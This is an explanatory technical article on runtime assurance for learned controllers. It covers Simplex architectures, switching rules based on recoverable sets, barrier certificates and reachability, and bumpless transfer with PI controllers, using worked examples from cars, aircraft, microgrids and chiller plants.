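# Handing control between learned controllers and conventional ones: how it works and where it fails

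## What does it mean to wrap a learned controller?

Runtime assurance lets a controller that nobody has proved safe run a machine while a better-understood system checks it and overrides it when necessary. Engineers use it for controllers that learn from data, because these often outperform the conventional controller already installed but have no safety guarantee. The parts that check and override the learned controller, together with the conventional controller that can take over, form a wrapper around it. A transfer of control between the two controllers, in either direction, is a hand-off.

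### Feedback loops and learned controllers

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot, or a building's cooling system. In a feedback loop, sensors measure the plant's state, a controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as valves and motors carry out the command. This changes the plant's state, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats.

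In many loops the controller works towards a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature. The PID controller, a standard industrial type, adds three terms based on the gap between the setpoint and the measurement: the gap's current size, its accumulated total over time and its rate of change. The rule fits on one line, and an engineer can work out on paper how a well-understood plant will respond to it.

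A neural network can take the same place in the loop. It is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns measurements into a command. Reinforcement learning is one way to set those numbers. The controller takes an action at each time step and receives a new observation and a numerical reward (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a cooling plant, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses the negative of the energy consumed in each five-minute step as the reward. The trained network is called a black box because nobody writes its control rule and nobody can read the rule off its numbers.

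### Why engineers wrap a controller they cannot verify

Verification means showing that a system meets its requirements, and there are established ways to do this for conventional controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pure pursuit, a geometric rule that steers a robot towards a point some distance ahead on its path. The rule is provably stable for certain values of this distance. Neural networks that learn the same task adapt better to complicated surroundings, but they generally lack such a proof.

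Testing does not fill the gap, because commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flight. Proof is also difficult. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) acknowledge notable work on provably safe neural controllers but find that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still described complete verification of realistic learning-based systems as out of reach in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. One reason they give is size. Another is that a safety requirement concerns objects and distances, while a network that works from camera images handles pixels, so it is hard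 even to state what a proof should establish.

Retraining also makes it harder to rely on proofs about a learned controller. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day on all the data collected so far, so a proof about one version of the network would not cover the next.

Wrapping a learned controller lets engineers prove the system safe by verifying the parts around the controller, which are small enough to verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they cannot verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. A verified checker then checks whether the list is in order, which takes far less work than sorting it. If the fast program is wrong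 or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains, and usually quick.

Sha points out that control is harder than sorting in one respect, because there may be no way to tell whether a command from a complex controller is correct. Engineers can often determine, however, whether the plant will still be in a manageable state after carrying it out. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others, even if their correctness can't be checked.

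Because this check concerns the plant rather than the controller's inner workings, the wrapped controller can be anything, including a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 went into a dive. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force had begun to fit in 2014, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as runtime assurance with a human as the unproven controller.

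They also say that verifying the wrapper gets no harder as the controller inside it grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. Engineers can also test new algorithms on real hardware at less risk. But they still need some confidence in the learned controller, and the guarantee holds only if the real plant stays close enough to the mathematical model of it.

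### What makes the built-in controller trustworthy

A wrapper needs a fallback, which is usually the built-in controller, the conventional one that came with the plant. People often call all such controllers "certified", although the grounds for trusting them fall into three different kinds.

Some are formally certified, meaning an authority has judged that they meet a set of standards. Sha's example is an autopilot approved at Level A of the aviation software standard DO-178B, the level for the most safety-critical functions. Certification draws on many kinds of evidence and need not include a mathematical proof.

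Other fallback controllers are verified mathematically, which is possible even if no regulator has examined them. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a design that uses a barrier certificate to establish the fallback's safety. A barrier certificate is a function of the plant's state that marks a boundary around the dangerous states, together with a proof that the plant will never cross that boundary while the fallback is in control.

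Many built-in controllers have neither, and engineers trust them because they have worked for years. Most chiller plants, which supply large buildings with cold water, run on rules that engineers drew from experience and basic physics. Long use also matters in aviation, where the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747. Sha defends the secondary controller by citing more than 25 years of service and its simplicity. But a service record covers only the conditions the old controller has met, and a learned controller may take the plant into conditions that the old one never produced.

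Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace prior proof of the fallback. Their method accepts fallbacks that work well in practice but are hard to verify in advance, including neural networks. It therefore relies more on the checks.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the standard design for a wrapper, is older than the present interest in learned controllers. Its inventors, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wanted factories and armed forces to be able to upgrade control software without shutting anything down. Their 1995 paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a research department that had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The change needed only a modified processing sequence and some new setpoints, and it had worked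 on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify that code had halted the whole process, and the line manager didn't want another attempt.

At the time, engineers usually protected against failure by running copies of the same program on several computers and acting on the majority's output. Sha and colleagues saw that this hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority overrides the new version's output, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail. Simplex instead pairs the new controller with a simpler, trusted one that need not produce the same output, so long as both satisfy the same safety requirements. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving to correct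 it. The researchers invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The researchers reported that performance could improve but could not fall below that of the trusted controller.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) reports a further application of the design, to the plasma deposition of thin films, a standard process in chip-making. Sha's 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", is the best-known statement of the general principle. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the principle as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

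*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the three parts of Simplex. The advanced controller runs the plant in normal conditions and is designed for performance. The baseline controller is designed only to keep the plant inside a region of safe operation. The decision module continually checks the plant's state and passes control to the baseline controller if the plant could leave that region before the next check. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified.

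From here on, "learned controller" means the advanced controller and "fallback" means the baseline controller. The decision module combines a monitor, which checks the plant's state and the learned controller's commands, with a switch that sends one controller's commands to the plant. The switch must hand control to the fallback while the plant is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

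A faulty program can also disable the fallback by overwriting its memory or using up the processor's time. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple fallback and that the fallback always runs on time. The 1995 design gave each subsystem a separate region of memory. To protect the timing, engineers could either count the processor time that each program used or give the fallback a higher priority.

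### Three ways to wrap, and a plant that uses all of them

Simplex in its original form wraps by switching. At any moment one controller has full command of the plant and the other has none.

A second method leaves the learned controller in place and uses a filter to edit its commands one at a time. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a filter as a function that takes the plant's state and the desired command and returns the command the plant will receive. The filter must first keep the plant within its safety constraints, and subject to that, it keeps the command as close as possible to the desired one, usually measured by the size of the difference between them. A safe command passes through unaltered. Suppose an aircraft flying in formation must stay at least 30 metres from its leader, and the learned controller commands a turn that would bring it too close. A filter can widen the turn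 slightly, whereas a switch would hand the whole aircraft to another controller. Designers can combine the two methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest editing for local violations and switching for more serious trouble, such as the failure of an assumption on which the safety case depends.

In the third arrangement, the learned controller only chooses setpoints, and conventional loops drive the actuators to reach them. Sha describes an aircraft with this structure. Its flight guidance system is too complex to be certified above Level C, but it steers the aircraft by sending commands to the Level A autopilot.

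All three occur together in the cooling experiments of Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. They worked at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each, a chiller plant cools water, pumps send the water through the building to absorb heat, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. The built-in controller is a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations, which turns equipment on and off and chooses each machine's setpoints. The learned controller could adjust the same things. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and considered about 100,000 candidate actions, each with 12 values. For each candidate, neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded any candidate it predicted would break a limit and chose among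 the rest.

The switch was in the building management system, the computer that normally runs the plant. The team modified it so that it could either follow its own rules or accept the learned controller's recommendations. The same system acted as a filter, running safety checks on each action and modifying it if necessary before passing it to the equipment. Most of the learned controller's outputs were setpoints, which conventional loops then tracked. A chiller, for example, has its own loop for reaching a given water temperature.

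The discarding step inside the learned controller is not part of the wrapper, although it looks like a further safeguard. A wrapper has to work when the controller's learned predictions are wrong. The discarding step relies on those predictions, and Luo and colleagues claim only that the limits hold if the predictions are right.

Setpoints also give less protection than one might expect. In a related study of chiller plants, *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PID controllers inside the building use the chilled water to hold room temperatures, and the learned controller adjusts only the chillers. Warmer water makes it harder for those PID controllers to reach their targets, so a bad setpoint can cause even a sound downstream loop to miss its target. In both studies the learned controller could also turn whole chillers off, which is a direct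 command rather than a setpoint.

Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building, compared with the rules Trane provided. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these figures as evidence from two live field experiments, which is weaker than evidence from a lasting deployment.

### The four hand-offs

Control of a wrapped plant can change hands in four ways, and each has a characteristic fault.

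Engagement gives control to the learned controller for the first time. If it starts without information about what the plant and the old controller were doing, the command can jump, making the plant lurch. Engineers call this jump a bump.

A scheduled hand-over happens at a set time or date. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the built-in rules so that both would run in similar weather. The incoming controller starts with the water temperatures and running machines left by the other, and it may be poorly suited to those conditions.

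In a forced fallback, the switch takes control from the learned controller because the monitor has detected a danger. This can happen too late, after the plant has left the states in which the fallback works.

A return gives control back to the learned controller after a forced fallback. If the return comes too soon, control can switch back and forth repeatedly, which Jäger and colleagues warn can destabilise a plant that either controller would keep stable on its own. Traditional Simplex avoids this problem because the baseline controller stays in control permanently once it takes over.

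## How does the switch decide when to take control away?

The switch has to act before the plant is in danger, because machines have momentum and the fallback needs time and room to work. How early it must act depends on the fallback. A car with strong brakes can get closer to a wall before braking than a car with weak ones, so its learned controller can stay in control longer.

### The recoverable set and the braking distance

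Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give a precise definition of the recoverable set. Let C be the set of states that break no safety rule. Let S₀ be a smaller set inside it where the fallback can hold the plant indefinitely, such as the states in which a car stands still. A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over there, keeps the plant inside C for a fixed time T and has it in S₀ at the end. If φ(t, x) is the state the plant reaches after the fallback has run it for a time t from state x, the recoverable set is

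R = {x in C : φ(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in S₀}.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 20 m/s and the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. At this speed, any state less than 40 metres from the wall is outside the recoverable set.

A switch that acts at 40 metres still lets the car crash if 0.3 seconds pass between the check and the braking, while the computer works, the signal travels and the brakes engage. The learned controller is still driving during that time, so the designer has to assume it gives its worst possible command, here an acceleration of 3 m/s². The car then covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3², or about 6.1 metres, and reaches 20.9 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.9²/10, or about 43.7 metres, so the car needs about 49.8 metres to stop. If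 the switch acts at 40 metres, braking begins with 33.9 metres left and the car hits the wall at about 9.9 m/s, or 36 km/h.

Of the extra 9.8 metres, 6 come from the delay alone and nearly 4 from the acceleration, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. For a delay τ and a worst-case acceleration a, the learned controller may keep control only while the distance d to the wall satisfies

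d > vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

If the monitor checks only at intervals, the designer must add the interval to τ, because a car that passes one check is not checked again until the next. For any plant, as for the car, the switch must hand over control unless the plant will stay safe until the fallback takes effect and will still be recoverable then.

### Why predicting danger is not enough

A simpler and popular rule is to simulate the learned controller a few seconds ahead and take control away if the simulation ends in a collision, but this rule can fail. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, using a plant with a starting state, a middle state and an unsafe state. The learned controller moves the plant from the start to the middle, which is itself safe, so a one-step prediction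 does not trigger the switch. From the middle state, however, both controllers lead to the unsafe one. Predicting more steps does not solve the problem in general, because a plant can have a longer series of safe states from which both controllers lead to the unsafe one.

The car has the same problem. At 20 m/s, a three-second prediction that assumes full acceleration triggers the alarm 73.5 metres from the wall, which leaves more than enough room to stop. At 40 m/s, it triggers the alarm at 133.5 metres, but the car needs about 179 metres to stop.

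Miller and colleagues prove that the rule becomes safe if the switch checks for recoverable states instead of merely safe ones. If the plant starts in the recoverable set, it never leaves, because the switch lets the learned controller act only after checking that the next state is in the set, and the fallback keeps the plant in the set by definition. The switch has to complete this check within a few milliseconds. Kim and colleagues note that exact calculation takes too long to run live on plants with many state variables, so engineers use faster tests that may reject some recoverable states but should never accept an unrecoverable one.

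### Barrier certificates

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) base the switching decision solely on the value of the barrier certificate, h. In their design, Barrier-based Simplex, h is negative in every unsafe state and positive only where the fallback can keep the plant safe. For the braking car, h could be the distance that would be left to the wall after a full stop, which is the current distance minus v²/10.

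In each control period the switch does the following:

1. It takes the command that the learned controller proposes and uses the plant's equations to work out how fast h would change under that command, how fast that rate would itself change, and so on.
2. It adds these terms up in a Taylor series to predict h at the end of the period.
3. It subtracts the largest error that cutting the series short could cause.
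4. It hands control to the fallback if the result is zero or less.

The switch also hands over if the plant could leave its permitted operating range within the period, because the error bound holds only inside that range.

The method gives the same answer for the car as the direct calculation. When the car accelerates at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s, h falls at 32 m/s, and the rate of fall grows by 4.8 m/s every second. Over 0.3 seconds, h drops by 32 × 0.3 + ½ × 4.8 × 0.3², or about 9.8 metres. The switch must therefore act while h is at least 9.8 metres, when the car is at least 49.8 metres from the wall.

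Almost all the work takes place before the plant runs. Damare and colleagues start with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the fallback settles the plant, and use an optimisation program to enlarge the region the function certifies step by step. This procedure needs polynomial equations, although engineers can rewrite some others in that form. During operation the switch only evaluates polynomials, and the barrier certificates in the study had 41 to 92 terms. An earlier barrier-based design was much slower because in every period it computed all the states the plant could reach. The safety proof assumes an accurate model and a known state, and Damare and colleagues leave noise to future work.

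The design was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the voltage of the solar panels' inverter within 3% of 480 volts, and the fallback was a conventional proportional controller. In three configurations of the microgrid, the learned controller never triggered the switch, and it brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, against 102 to 116 for the fallback.

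To find out how early the switch acts, the researchers replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch acted after 127.4 control periods on average, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. Each period lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch acted about 9 milliseconds early. When it acted, the voltage was less than half a percent below the limit, so the rule left very little of the safe range unused.

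The researchers also looked for adversarial inputs, slightly altered measurements that lead the network to give an unrecoverable command. They searched from 100,000 starting states and found eight, six and five such inputs in the three configurations. All 19 led to a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the switch active. This is good evidence that the logic works but weaker evidence that it tolerates a poor model, because the simulator's average voltage differed from the model's by at most 0.12%.

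The neural network ran on an off-campus computer and the round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each command arrived one control period late. The switch ran inside the simulator and checked each late command against the current state, so the delay could hurt the network's performance but did not weaken the check.

### Real-time reachability

A barrier certificate takes mathematical work for each new plant and set of limits. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) instead recompute the plant's possible future states at every step. They tested this on one-tenth-scale racing cars, with walls, cones and other cars as obstacles.

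Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates where the car could go if it held the learned controller's proposed command for one second. It represents the car's state as a box, with a range of values each for position, speed and heading, and uses the equations of motion to move the box forward in small time steps. The calculation always rounds outward, so the boxes contain every state the car could reach. The monitor does the same for the other cars, assuming they keep their present speed and direction. If any of the car's boxes overlaps an obstacle or another car's boxes, the switch hands control to the fallback. While time remains, the monitor repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which gives tighter boxes and removes some false alarms.

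This rule predicts danger without testing whether the state is recoverable, so Miller and colleagues' objection applies to it. Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon after measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s, so the horizon substitutes for a recoverable set only at those speeds. They did not verify the fallback, a slow controller that steers towards the widest gap and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre.

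The learned controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. According to the paper's tables, it collided in 41 of 60 one-minute simulated runs without the switch and in 12 of 60 with it. A conventional path-following controller went from 34 collisions to none. But a switch can make a system less safe if its fallback is unsound. A third controller, the faster version of the gap-steering fallback, had six collisions without the switch and ten with it. All ten came at the lowest speed in the less crowded races, where it had not collided on its own.

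Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in later runs by looking much further ahead, but the fallback then had control far more of the time. Wider error ranges also gave the fallback more control. With exact values for the car's physical parameters, the neural network had control 80% of the time. Its share fell to 63% when the parameters could be wrong by 20%, and to 38% when they could be wrong by 45%. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network's share with the 45% error range was below 2%, because the boxes were so large that nearly every command looked dangerous.

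Each check was allowed 25 milliseconds. On the car's own small computer, the average check took about 10 milliseconds, and at most 0.03% of checks ran over the limit. On a laptop running the simulation, nearly 3% ran over. The computers ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a task finishes on time.

### Storing a checked plan

Barrier certificates need a fallback that engineers have verified, and Musau and colleagues assumed theirs was safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) need neither a verified fallback nor that assumption, because their switch runs only plans it has checked. They point out that engineers can compute a trusted fallback and its switching rule directly when the plant's equations and limits are linear, but have no direct method for most other plants.

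Each step of Black-Box Simplex goes as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the plant would remain safe forever, with the last command repeated without end.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, the old plan stays.
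5. The switch sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the plan.

For the car, a plan would be one command from the learned controller followed by braking to a stop. As long as the monitor accepts each new plan, the learned controller drives. If the monitor rejects one, the car follows the rest of the previous plan, whose next command is to brake.

The system starts with a plan that is safe forever and replaces it only with another such plan. This proves safety, because every command that reaches the plant comes from a safe plan. A switch that rejected every plan would be safe too, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a theorem about performance. Under this theorem, the learned controller keeps control at every step if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback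 therefore reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe.

Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only if all the safe states form a recoverable set for the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues' proof does not need that condition because it requires plans that stay safe forever. Someone must then establish this from a simulation of limited length. For a car, it is enough that the plan ends with the car stopped. In a test with simulated robots, a plan ended with the robots not accelerating and on paths that never cross. Aircraft cannot stop, so their plans had to end with the wings nearly level and every pair of aircraft moving apart for several seconds.

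In the robot test, twelve robots on a circle swapped sides. The monitor rejected a proposed plan ten times, but all the robots arrived and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum of 1.7. With seven robots, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds when it allowed for sensor error and about 2 milliseconds when it allowed for random disturbances, well within the 0.3 seconds between commands.

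The aircraft test used simulated F-16s that flew towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the aircraft strayed less from their intended paths under Black-Box Simplex, which kept them at least 1,600 feet apart, compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone. With 15 aircraft, the smallest gap under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

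The checks took more computation for aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions. A live system with that many aircraft would need faster or parallel code.

### Choosing how long the learned controller may continue

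Kim and colleagues compare three methods that also test the fallback's manoeuvre by simulation.

Model predictive shielding checks almost the same plan as Black-Box Simplex. It simulates the learned controller for one control interval and the fallback after that. If the simulated plant stays safe and ends in S₀, the learned controller keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

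A backup control barrier function adjusts the learned controller's commands instead of switching to the fallback. It simulates the fallback from the current state, and h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. The method then finds the command closest to the learned controller's that satisfies ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. This lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small.

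The third method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the learned controller can continue before the fallback has to take over. It first tries a plan with a long period under the learned controller, such as ten seconds, followed by the fallback. If that plan fails, it tries shorter periods until one succeeds. If none does, the fallback takes over at once. After a successful search, the learned controller can run for several intervals before another search is necessary.

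Gatekeeper's search has no advantage over model predictive shielding for the car accelerating towards the wall, because waiting never makes it easier to stop. At 80 metres from the wall, gatekeeper would calculate that the car can accelerate for another 1.15 seconds, but both methods would leave the learned controller in control at that distance. The methods differ when the fallback's manoeuvre is blocked now but will be possible later.

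Kim and colleagues built two simulated tests of this kind. In the first, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through, moving faster than the robot. The fallback drove the robot into a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and the fallback moved it to another lane by crossing a lane with traffic. The controllers inside the wrappers were conventional, but the switching rules would work the same way with learned ones. The results are averages over five runs.

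| Test | Method | Commands left unchanged | Goal reached | Computing time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms in parallel) |
| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.6 ms |
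| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.6 ms (3.0 ms in parallel) |

In the corridor, the first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then drove to the goal. On the motorway, the first two methods began an unnecessary lane change. The wrapped controller's own path was safe, but these methods tested whether the fallback's manoeuvre was safe at that moment.

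Part of this advantage is proven. Given the same model and fallback, gatekeeper leaves the learned controller in control wherever model predictive shielding does, because the single interval that shielding tests is among those gatekeeper tries. The size of the advantage is less certain, because five runs of two purpose-built tests provide little evidence about other plants, and an inventor of gatekeeper co-wrote the paper.

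Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding if it searches over too short a time or in steps that are too coarse. A poor fallback also limits all three methods, because it can recover from fewer states. Gatekeeper has another drawback when the wrapped controller is a neural network. To let the network run for ten seconds, gatekeeper must predict its commands for those ten seconds, and if the network works from camera images, the prediction requires simulated images too.

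### Measuring the margin

Most of these tests give only a yes or a no and don't show how quickly the fallback would bring the plant back to normal. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, also certify the speed of recovery. They prove in advance that within a tube around a path the fallback follows, any deviation from the path shrinks at a rate γ or faster. If the switch acts at time τ while the plant is inside the tube, the plant's distance from the path at a later time t is at most e^(−γ(t − τ)) times its distance at τ. If γ is 0.5 per second, for example, the distance halves in about 1.4 seconds or less. To test whether a state is recoverable, the monitor compares the state's distance from the path with the tube's radius, without simulating the fallback.

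Their main argument is that robots perform best near their physical limits, for instance when tyres are about to slip, but models are least accurate there, so a calm recovery is easier to certify than an aggressive manoeuvre. They report that their method repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car from an aggressive line in the rain. The method still needs some prediction, because the algorithm that schedules the hand-off predicts how both controllers will behave.

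### Letting a computer learn the switching rule

A switch that allows only recoverable states can take control away unnecessarily. Miller and colleagues give the example of a learned controller that moves the plant into a state from which the fallback would fail, and then moves it safely back by itself. The switch would prevent this, although no harm would follow.

They therefore use reinforcement learning to train the switch itself. It receives a reward, for example 1, for every step in which the learned controller has command, and a large penalty if the plant becomes unsafe. They prove that the penalty must be r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) for a plant with n states and a largest reward r, where γ is now the discount factor. Any run that ends in an unsafe state then has a negative total, so the best possible rule must be safe if its total is zero or more. In the experiments they replaced n with the number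 of time steps in a run, which gives a penalty of nearly 1,500 for runs of 400 steps with γ at 0.995.

In simulated tests with cars and aircraft following a leader, the trained switches caused no violations, even from starting positions outside their training. They often used the learned controller over 50% more than rules that predict danger did, but in two of the five scenarios a reachability rule used it more. In most scenarios the recoverable set was too hard to compute, so the conventional rules checked only for safe states. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a trained switch compares with a rule that checks the recoverable set.

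The theorem also covers only the best possible rule, which training does not always find. The researchers kept the best of the trained networks that were safe in evaluation, so its safety was tested but not proved. The trained switch is itself a neural network with at least half a million adjustable numbers. If it lets the plant enter states from which the fallback would fail, safety depends on the learned controller behaving as it did in training, a dependence that a wrapper is meant to remove.

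### What the safety proofs assume

The proofs behind the other methods differ in detail but have much the same premises, and a guarantee lapses if the real plant violates any that its proof relies on:

- The plant is in a recoverable state when the learned controller first takes command. Black-Box Simplex needs a checked plan before the first step. For the F-16s this was to fly in clockwise circles forever.
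- The model, together with its stated error bounds, covers everything the real plant can do.
- The monitor knows the plant's true state, or a range that contains it.
- The list of unsafe states is complete, and other moving objects behave as the model allows. A car that swerves suddenly may leave no safe manoeuvre at all.
- The fallback keeps the plant safe from every state that the monitor treats as recoverable, using only the braking, thrust or power that the plant really has. In Black-Box Simplex the checks on each stored plan replace this premise.
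- The rule allows for the whole delay between the measurement and the fallback's first effect on the plant.
- Each check finishes on time, or the switch has a safe action ready if it does not.
- The monitor and switch work correctly, and no fault in the learned controller can disable them or the fallback.

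## What happens to the plant at the moment of transfer?

Even a switch that acts in time can jolt the plant. The command changes from the outgoing controller's value to the incoming controller's, and these can differ even when both controllers are sound. The incoming controller may also start with an out-of-date internal state, because its commands had no effect on the plant while it was idle.

### An idle controller with old memory

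Most built-in controllers have such a memory. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Without its rate-of-change term, a PID controller becomes a PI controller, whose command is

u = Kₚe + I.

Here e is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement), Kₚ is the proportional gain, and I is the integral term, which accumulates past error at the rate Kᵢe. When the plant is at its setpoint, e is zero and the whole command comes from I.

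Suppose a learned controller keeps a plant at its setpoint by holding a valve 70% open. The fallback is a PI controller that last ran when 40% was enough, so its integral term is still 40. At handover, it commands 40 and the valve immediately closes by 30 percentage points. The plant then drifts from its setpoint until the integral term returns to 70. If the integral gain Kᵢ is 0.5, the accumulated error must reach 30/0.5 = 60 unit-seconds, for example an average of 2 units for 30 seconds. A different proportional gain would change how this error is spread over time but not the total.

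Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, analyse the general case for linear controllers and plants. They compare the real system with an ideal one in which the incoming controller has been connected all along. Let Δ(tₛ) be the difference between the two at the switching time tₛ, counting both the plant's state and the controller's memory. At a later time t the difference is

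Δ(t) = Φ(t, tₛ) Δ(tₛ),

where Φ describes how the new feedback loop carries any disturbance forward in time. The disturbance is therefore proportional to the initial mismatch, and it fades as fast as the new loop settles.

This formula does not include the size of the jump in the command, and Yamé and Kinnaert conclude that a jump can be harmless. When a fallback takes over a speeding car and brakes, the command has to jump. But a hand-off with no jump can still go badly. Suppose a valve is at 70 when a fallback takes over with two memory terms, an integral term at 90 and a slowly fading filter term at −20. The terms add up to 70, so the valve stays still at the hand-off, but the command drifts towards 90 as the filter term fades.

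### Integrator wind-up

Leaving the fallback PI controller running while it is idle can push its integral term further from the value needed at transfer. Suppose the learned controller saves energy by holding the plant 2 units below the fallback's setpoint. The fallback cannot correct this error, so its integral term keeps growing, which engineers call integrator wind-up. In 60 seconds it gains 0.5 × 2 × 60 = 60 points and goes from 40 to 100. With a proportional gain of 5, the fallback's command is then 110%. If the hand-off happens now, the valve jumps from 70% to its limit of 100%.

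After another minute the integral term is 160, and the valve would stay fully open long after the hand-off. When the plant has overshot its setpoint by 2 units, the integral term falls by only one point per second, so the command takes 50 seconds to fall from 150 to 100. The valve begins to close only once the command is below 100.

Wind-up also occurs without a hand-off, for example when a plant cannot reach its setpoint or an actuator does not respond, according to the course text *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*, attributes both wind-up and the jolt at a hand-off to the same instability. An integrator that has no influence on its own input grows without limit under any constant error. Sala's cases include override schemes, in which one controller is inactive until it takes over from another, like the fallback in a wrapper.

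### Tracking

Tracking prevents both problems by making the idle controller's output follow the command that the plant actually receives. For a PI controller, the integral term must be

I = u_actual − Kₚe.

If the valve is at 70, the error is 2 and the proportional gain is 5, the integral term starts at 70 − (5 × 2) = 60. The fallback's command at the hand-off is therefore 10 + 60 = 70, so the valve does not move. The integral term then rises by one point per second, and the fallback gradually brings the plant to its own setpoint.

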